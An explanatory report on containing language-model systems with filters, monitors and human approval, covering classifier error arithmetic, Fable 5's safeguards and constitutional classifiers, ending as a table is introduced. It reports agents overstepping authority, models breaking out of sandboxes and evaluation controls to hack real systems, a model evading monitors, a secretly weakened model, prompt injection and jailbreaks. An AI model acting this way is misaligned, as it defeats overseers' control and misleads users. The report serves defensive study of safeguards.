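# Containing general-purpose AI with filters, monitoring and human approval

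## What containment means for general-purpose AI

Containing an AI system means checking its inputs, outputs and actions from outside to limit the harm it can do, without relying on the system to behave well. The systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to answer requests in text. Companies sell them as general-purpose products, and the same model can draft a letter or look for faults in a bank's software. Many also work as agents, carrying out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages.

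Most of the automated checks around these models use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text or an action is to belong to a category such as "harmful". A filter uses that score to block or redirect a request or a response before it takes effect. A monitor examines conversations or agent runs for signs of harm, either as they happen or afterwards. Human approval holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. Developers rarely rely on any one of these alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers as combining safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that a single failure does less damage.

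### From request to action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from an internal log of agent misbehaviour at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A programmer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the programmer's own machine and some on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, worked out a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the programmer may have meant only the local copies.

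In a system with every safeguard in place, an input filter first checks the programmer's message before the model answers. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, explains that input filters detect attempts to misuse a model, while output filters catch unsafe responses before they reach the user. An input filter can assess only the request. It can block a request for help with a weapon, but it correctly lets the programmer's four words through because nothing in them is harmful.

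The request then goes to the model, which has been trained to decline some requests. A refusal would end the process, but containment does not depend on one. If the model answers, an output filter checks the reply and can block harmful text, even when the request looked innocent. In a plain chat, this is the last check before the user reads the answer. An agent's reply, however, may contain a tool call, a single action that the agent asks surrounding software to carry out. Here the tool call is the delete command. The text around it may be unobjectionable, because the harm lies in what the command would do to the shared server. A safeguard can judge that harm only if it has information about what the user authorised.

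Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a separate classifier for this step. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, but shell commands and anything that reaches beyond the project go to the classifier. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, the text that comes back from files, web pages and commands, because they can contain hostile instructions. As a result, when a user asks to cancel "my job" and the agent names a particular job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code works from the same restricted material,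 whereas the one in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool outputs and can run its own read-only queries. The restricted material is enough in the branch case, where the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, so Anthropic's classifier would block the deletion.

A person can review the proposed command in place of the classifier or after it. The programmer knows what "old" was supposed to mean, which no classifier does. But people who receive mostly harmless approval prompts stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they receive. In a study commissioned by the company, paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

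Some systems combine monitoring and approval, such as the one OpenAI describes for its GPT-6 Astra model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions while a task runs and stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then review the action before the task continues. When software calls the model directly, the task ends instead. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this monitor reads the model's reasoning, which can reveal an intention before any harmful act if the reasoning is informative. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to try.

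The last measure is offline monitoring, which works on records after the event. It can compare many conversations and find a pattern that no single request reveals. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Ben Clifford describes the usual consequence, in which a user whose requests an input filter keeps blocking may receive a warning, lose some access or face a ban. Offline monitoring comes too late to prevent an action the AI has already taken, such as deleting a branch.

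### Why the checks sit outside the model

A general-purpose model accepts any request that someone can put into words, so its developer cannot list every use and approve each one in advance, whereas the makers of a payroll program can list and test all its functions. The developer also cannot simply remove dangerous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that the biology that lets a model help with vaccines might also help someone modify a pathogen, and that a model may develop a dangerous ability from individually harmless training material. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who wants it and why, which becomes clear, if at all, only when someone uses the system.

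The obvious alternative to containment is to train the model to behave well. Developers do this by showing the model examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that people, or other models, prefer. The Frontier Model Forum judges that current methods of this kind change a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Anthropic makes the same distinction in *How we contain Claude across products*, where it says that training and other model-level measures shape what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it can do.

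A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can be strong. OpenAI tested Astra on cyberattack jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on deliberately difficult requests, but it still leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to handle.

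OpenAI still regards alignment, the effort to train a model so that its aims and conduct match what people intend, as the main way to prevent misbehaviour, with monitoring as an added layer. It hopes future models will be so well aligned that the monitors never trigger. If that happens, outside checks will use computing power and cause interruptions for little benefit. But a developer needs some way to find out how close its models are to that point, and OpenAI values monitoring partly because it exposes where alignment still falls short.

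### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts. One source is the user, who may be malicious or careless, as when someone tells an agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Input filters are mainly meant to catch malicious requests, and the evidence of these is usually in the conversation.

A model can also take a damaging action that nobody requested, even when there is no hostile text anywhere. Anthropic's engineers distinguish between overeager agents, which understand the goal but overstep their authority in pursuing it, agents that make honest mistakes, and agents that pursue goals of their own. Anthropic tuned its classifier to the first two because it had real examples of both, but the remedy in every case is to block the action. More capable models make fewer errors, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions. To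 finish a task, Claude models have broken out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach.

A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have since said that some of their models also hacked real systems during tests before release.

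The remaining source is outside attackers, who reach an agent through its tools, its files or the network. They often use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads to turn it away from what its user wants. The user has done nothing wrong, so an input filter that examines only the user's message will miss the attack.

Some harms fall outside this scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, alongside malicious use and malfunctions. Many individually harmless requests may together change an occupation, and checking each request separately will not detect the change.

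### Supervising and restricting

Writers on AI use "containment" in two senses. One is supervising what a system does by reading its inputs and outputs, judging its actions and stopping the bad ones. The other is restricting what the system can do by keeping files, networks or passwords out of its reach. Anthropic reserves the word for restriction and treats human approval as a separate approach. This report uses "containment" to mean supervision and treats restriction as a complement to it.

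Access limits and supervision each cover cases that the other cannot. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that sent login credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes would find no mismatch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the credentials from being sent. Supervision is useful when an agent has permission to delete old branches on a shared server and might delete the wrong ones, because a boundary around the machine does not distinguish between them. The team could withdraw the permission, but then the agent could no longer do that part of its job. Supervision lets the agent keep the access while blocking a particular use of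 it.

Restriction is the older idea. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it leaked nothing to its owner. Forbidding the program all contact with other programs would be enough, but Lampson judged that rule "quite impractical", and even a well-guarded program might leak information through covert channels, side effects that nobody designed for communication. Whether the program did its job correctly was a separate problem, with no general technical remedy short of certifying the program itself, an approach that leads to machine-checked proof. Roman Yampolskiy applied the confinement problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), studied an "oracle" that acts on the world only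 by answering questions, and found even that hard to control. These researchers were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability at most intellectual tasks, and often called the remedy boxing. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), treated boxing, confinement and containment as synonyms. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), the same three researchers had warned that the tests to show whether an AGI is safe to test might themselves be unsafe, which fairly describes what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. They also noted that an AI allowed to answer only a few multiple-choice questions cannot talk its way out of the box, but is not much use either. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) described the function of a box as preventing, detecting or otherwise controlling what passes between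 an AI and people. That comes close to a definition of present-day filtering, which developers came to need once they were selling the public conversations with a model.

### Measuring a safeguard's errors

A safeguard that judges requests or actions will sometimes stop something harmless or let something harmful through. Anthropic ran an early version of the Claude Code classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, which it treated as harmless, and on 52 dangerous actions it had collected from real sessions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it published.

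| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous actions | about 43 | about 9 | 52 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. Here it is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard lets through. Here it is 9 out of 52, or about 17%. Because the sample has only 52 harmful cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

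Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It is calculated from the table's "Blocked" column, where 43 of 83 cases were harmful, or about 52%, whereas each error rate uses a single row. The 52% only illustrates the calculation, because Anthropic gathered the two sets separately and their relative sizes do not reflect how often agents do dangerous things. The same classifier has lower precision when harm is rarer.

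A threshold is the score at which a classifier blocks or flags an action. Lowering it catches more harm but stops more legitimate work, and raising it does the opposite. The Claude Code classifier gives a yes or a no instead of a score, but its two stages involve the same trade-off. Anthropic instructed the quick first stage to err on the side of blocking. On its own, that stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, about 850 in the sample. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first has flagged, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic calls the result a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for people who read every command carefully before approving it.

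## Deciding what to block and how strictly

A filter's error rates are meaningful only after the developer has decided what it should catch. A usage policy that forbids help with cyberattacks leaves much of this undecided, because defenders use most of the same methods as attackers. The developer has to break the policy down into activities, decide which to allow, and describe each precisely enough for a classifier to learn the difference from examples.

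Anthropic has published such a breakdown for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations may use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model at the time and all but the most skilled human experts. The company considered Fable 5 fit for general sale because of the safeguards around it.

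### Turning a policy into categories

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories. Two cover dual-use work, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the examples below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Category | What places an activity there | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
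|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Far more useful to attackers than to defenders, openly criminal, or capable of very great harm | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Great potential for harm, but part of security professionals' daily work | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models miss | Block for now |
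| Low-risk dual use | Used more for defence than for attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement. Taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign, while debugging malware counts as prohibited. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but blocks them anyway because they are so common in real attacks. Cheating in video games and fraud fall outside the scheme, though separate classifiers cover some such topics.

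In the two middle categories, the wording of a request often doesn't show whether the user is legitimate. A tester hired by a company and a thief could both ask, in identical words, how to get from one employee's account into the rest of the company's network. Anthropic distinguishes them by who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a classifier that reads the conversation has no reliable evidence of either, because a thief can also claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk dual-use requests from everybody until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. The uncertainty matters less for low-risk work, where most users are doing defensive work and an attacker gains little.

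Whether to block a search for vulnerabilities depends instead on what other models can do. Anthropic let Fable 5 look for flaws that widely available models could also find, because it judged that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them. It aimed to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Which searches fall into that group changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. The rule is also hard for a filter to apply, because nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

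### The safety margin

Fable 5's filters also block some requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. A classifier's score is an imperfect estimate of how dangerous a request is, so a threshold set exactly where danger begins would let through every dangerous request that scored a little too low. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, and a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. Anthropic calls the range between this threshold and the start of real danger the safety margin. Users see the model turn down reasonable requests that fall within it.

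The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter may reach only material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Within days, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and classed the episode as an intrusion into the margin.

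The US government took it more seriously and applied export controls to Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

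A filter can have low error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter flags 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is about 0.9%.

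The general formula is

precision = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

where c is the share of harmful cases that the filter catches, b is the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) and f is the false-positive rate. When b is as small as one in 10,000, the harmless cases dominate the bottom line of the fraction. Catching all 100 harmful conversations instead of 95 would raise the precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate does far more:

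| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Lowering the false-positive rate tenfold cuts the share of harmless conversations that the filter interrupts from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, it also cuts review time from about 840 hours to about 90. The filter still raises more than ten false alarms for every real case.

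Widening the safety margin might catch two or three of the five missed conversations and interrupt thousands more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed conversation could do. If one of the five could lead to a biological weapon, a developer can reasonably accept thousands of interruptions to catch it. Interrupting that many harmless conversations would never be justified just to filter out rude language.

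### Responding to a flag

If 99 flags in 100 are mistaken, the developer needs a response that innocent people can tolerate. Banning every flagged user would be unjustifiable. Refusing to answer is milder, but it still leaves people with legitimate questions without an answer.

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers it instead and the user sees a notice. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic considers redirecting requests a far better experience than refusing them. This approach works only while the developer has a model that is useful but too weak to be dangerous.

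Redirection also makes a product harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The two models were given different tasks, so the gap may not reflect a difference in ability. The combined score of 22.0% put Fable 5 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 24.0%. That score mixes results from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in proportions that change whenever Anthropic adjusts a filter.

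A warning disrupts an innocent user less than either of these, since the conversation can continue. It does nothing to stop a determined user, so it suits minor breaches and first offences. Queuing a flagged conversation for human review brings in better judgement, but at a precision of 0.9% the reviewers would read about 106 conversations for each harmful one they found. Unless the service withholds its answer until the review is finished, the user will have read it before the reviewers decide. The developer also has to store the conversation so that the reviewers can read it.

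The remaining option is to give a worse answer without telling the user. This can make a filter harder to evade, because people trying to get past it learn something from every block they can see. Anthropic chose this option for one kind of request when it launched Fable 5, and dropped it a day later.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. The difficulty was making the safeguards both strong and precise, and Anthropic prioritized strength at launch.

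The effect was greatest in biology, where it blocked almost every question. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein software, although nobody had trained them for the task. Anthropic feared that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

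Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that beneficial and dangerous biology overlap outside vaccines too, giving the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic chose to release the model with a crude filter because a precise one would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and nobody could have used the model for anything until then.

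Complaints followed at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, but stopped doing so soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The company's early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters, but a biologist could trigger them with almost every question.

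The angriest reaction was to a hidden safeguard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document, which disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without notifying users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

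Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reasons. The company was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also hold back those most willing to break the terms.

Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, accepted in Interconnects that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, and asked why it had not used one for AI research too. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI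 safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power.

The case against secrecy is the stronger of the two, and it holds even for someone who shares Anthropic's worries about competitors. People can report a visible mistake, as they did with the protein question, but a researcher who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model cannot tell whether the safeguard misfired or the model failed. Nobody reports the error, so the developer has less evidence to correct it. The 0.03% figure also understates the damage, because everyone who works near the restricted subject has reason to doubt every answer. Howard's objection, which is about who may use the most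 capable models, applies just as much to a visible block.

The day after launch, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction but kept it in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. Requests about frontier AI development would now go openly to Opus 4.8, like those about biology. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

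### Loosening the filters

Over the following months Anthropic narrowed what it blocked. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's rules on what to allow so that they described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August 2026 Anthropic reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. Fable 5 could now explain a laboratory result or help a student, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

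Cybersecurity came next. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code than under Fable 5's previous filters. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still passes to another model any requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests. Fable 5.2, the newest release, followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

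If these reductions compound, roughly one in six of Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks and one in eleven of its original biology blocks would remain. These estimates are rough because Anthropic did not measure every step on the same products.

Fewer blocks don't necessarily mean a more accurate classifier. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the categories it chose to block, so the filter was working as intended when it blocked a hired penetration tester who meant no harm. Part of the 60% reduction in Fable 5.1 came from Anthropic's decision to permit searching for vulnerabilities. A filter can also block less because it misses more harmful requests, which the percentages don't measure. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

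### Exemptions for vetted users

For some defenders, even a narrower filter blocks too much. Writing for Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that refusals slow security teams down during live attacks, while attackers can choose models that do not refuse. Bianco's main example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The company's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, which delayed the response while staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and few organisations could have switched as quickly.

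Bianco's argument is strongest where attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because a filter then burdens only the people who obey it. It is weaker for abilities that no freely available model has. Anthropic drew the same distinction when it first decided which vulnerabilities Fable 5 could look for. Bianco believes downloadable models have closed most of the gap, which would leave fewer abilities worth withholding.

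Developers' main answer to the defenders is vetted access. Checking who the users are supplies the context that the text of a request lacks. It also changes the base rate, since a request for an exploit is much less likely to be malicious when it comes from an established security firm. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
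|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

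Even two days is a long time for a team that finds it needs access in the middle of an attack, so the program mainly helps those who apply in advance. It also favours established organisations. An individual has to show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and cannot go beyond Defense Access. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but lacks the usual industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. Security firms need further approval before using the models for clients. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. Every tier forbids some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

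Biologists have fewer ways to get access. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for cybersecurity work does not lift the biology filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

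Vetted users also give up some privacy, because the Cyber Verification Program normally requires Anthropic to retain their data to watch for misuse. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping traffic on models of that class for 30 days from all users, including business customers. It promised to log all human access to the data, delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not train models on it. The records help Anthropic detect attacks that span many requests and find false positives. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that business customers depend on but do not operate.

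Anthropic has since designed an alternative for business customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, automated checks will run on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic won't need to retain them. By default, the customer's staff, not Anthropic's, will do any human review. Until that system is available, some eligible customers can use the models with no data retention.

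## Building filters for inputs and outputs

Once a developer has chosen its categories, it needs software that can apply them to millions of requests. A list of forbidden words cannot do this alone, because a pharmacist and a poisoner use the same chemical names. Many filters are therefore language models themselves.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic built such a filter to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An amateur needs many correct answers in a row to build a weapon, so the researchers worried less about a single leaked answer than about a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Anthropic has since replaced the design, but the new one keeps most of the steps.

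### From written rules to training examples

Building the filter starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what it should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. They permit listing common medications, describing household chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry. The permissions matter as much as the prohibitions, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry is unlikely to learn to distinguish a question about bleach from one about nerve gas.

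A classifier learns from examples, but real requests for help with nerve agents are rare, so the engineers generated examples with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. This model wrote requests covering every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed the cases in which the helpful-only model had refused anyway.

A classifier trained only on these examples would have learned to recognise one model's plain English, so the team translated and paraphrased them, combined them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. It also added large pools of harmless requests and answers, collected from outside contractors rather than customers' conversations. Larger classifiers, more examples and more kinds of variation generally raised the share of jailbreaks the filter caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

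Because the rules are ordinary text, a developer can change what the filter blocks by editing them, generating new examples and retraining the filter. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter this way, rewriting the rules took several weeks, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

### Reading the request and the answer

The 2025 design has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier's task is harder because chat products display an answer while the model is still producing it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A filter that checked only finished answers would either keep the user from seeing anything until the answer was complete or flag harmful text after the user had read it.

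The output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. As soon as an estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the answer. Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label, which applies to the whole answer. The engineers compared that label with a prediction at every token t:

prediction at t = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

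Here s(t) is the classifier's score after token t, and ω is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early in training, each token's own score counts, which makes learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts, which matches the filter in use, where one high score ends the answer.

Each classifier added protection. The team tested the models on a sample of the requests that hired testers had written to get past the safeguards. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and training to refuse lowered that rate only to about 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

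The first version was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, varied the examples more and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved filter for chemical weapons refused an extra 0.38%, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for Claude's own refusals. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A filter built the same way for the team's original, broader set of weapons rules refused about 1.74% of traffic.

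Even a good classifier depends on the software around it. In one case, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so a tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the exchange as a whole

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported a weakness in using separate classifiers for the request and the answer. Testers had found ways to split the harm between the request and the answer so that neither looked dangerous by itself.

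Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. It first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring as the model writes the answer. This required no new training method, because the existing input classifier could already do it. Testers found serious vulnerabilities at about half the previous rate. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute, though, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the requests.

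To reduce the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier in front of the strong one. It costs about a third as much and reads every exchange, but passes on only about 10% of them. Like the quick first stage in Claude Code, it can be oversensitive because a flag only leads to a second check. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient strong classifier accounted for a factor of 3, and the two-stage arrangement and other changes accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

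### The arithmetic of two stages

An invented example shows where the savings come from. Suppose the cheap classifier costs 1 unit per conversation and sends 5% of traffic to a strong classifier that costs 20 units. The average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units

instead of the 20 units it would take to run the strong classifier on everything. Suppose also that the cheap classifier passes on 98% of harmful conversations and the strong one catches 95% of those it receives. Together they catch

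0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, the two-stage filter misses 69. The strong classifier alone would miss 50, assuming it also catches 95% of all harmful conversations. The two-stage filter therefore misses 19 more but costs the developer a tenth as much.

Some of the saved compute can be used to reduce those misses. If the first classifier sent on 10% of traffic instead of 5%, the average compute would be 3 units. If it then sent on 99.5% of harmful conversations, the filter would catch about 94.5% of them. However sensitive the first classifier is, the filter can't catch more than the strong classifier would alone, because the strong classifier makes the final decision.

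The multiplication is correct only if the 95% describes the conversations that the strong classifier receives. If developers instead test each classifier separately on the same set of harmful conversations, as they often do, the combined figure could be anywhere from 93%, if the two never miss the same conversation, to 95%, if the strong classifier misses every conversation that the first one misses.

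Running two classifiers in sequence also reduces false alarms, because the service blocks a harmless conversation only if both flag it. If the first classifier, which uses little compute, flags 5% of harmless conversations and the stronger second one wrongly blocks 1% of those, the service interrupts only 0.05% of harmless conversations.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's cheap classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, because it cost a third as much per exchange as the strong one but read ten times as many exchanges. This limited the savings, and any further reduction had to come from the cheap classifier, which read every exchange.

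### Using the model's own activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer, before it chooses the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. The model computes them anyway, so the simplest probe, a linear one, adds only a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

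The probe needed two changes to its training so that it could judge answers still being written. The first averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot get a whole answer flagged as harmful. The second gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this, training would penalize the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

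The finished probe stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as the strong classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or pairing two ordinary classifiers.

In Anthropic's final design, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the strong classifier. The probe contributes 55% of the weight in the final score and the classifier 45%. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of those the probe had sent to the classifier.

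The table compares the four designs. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

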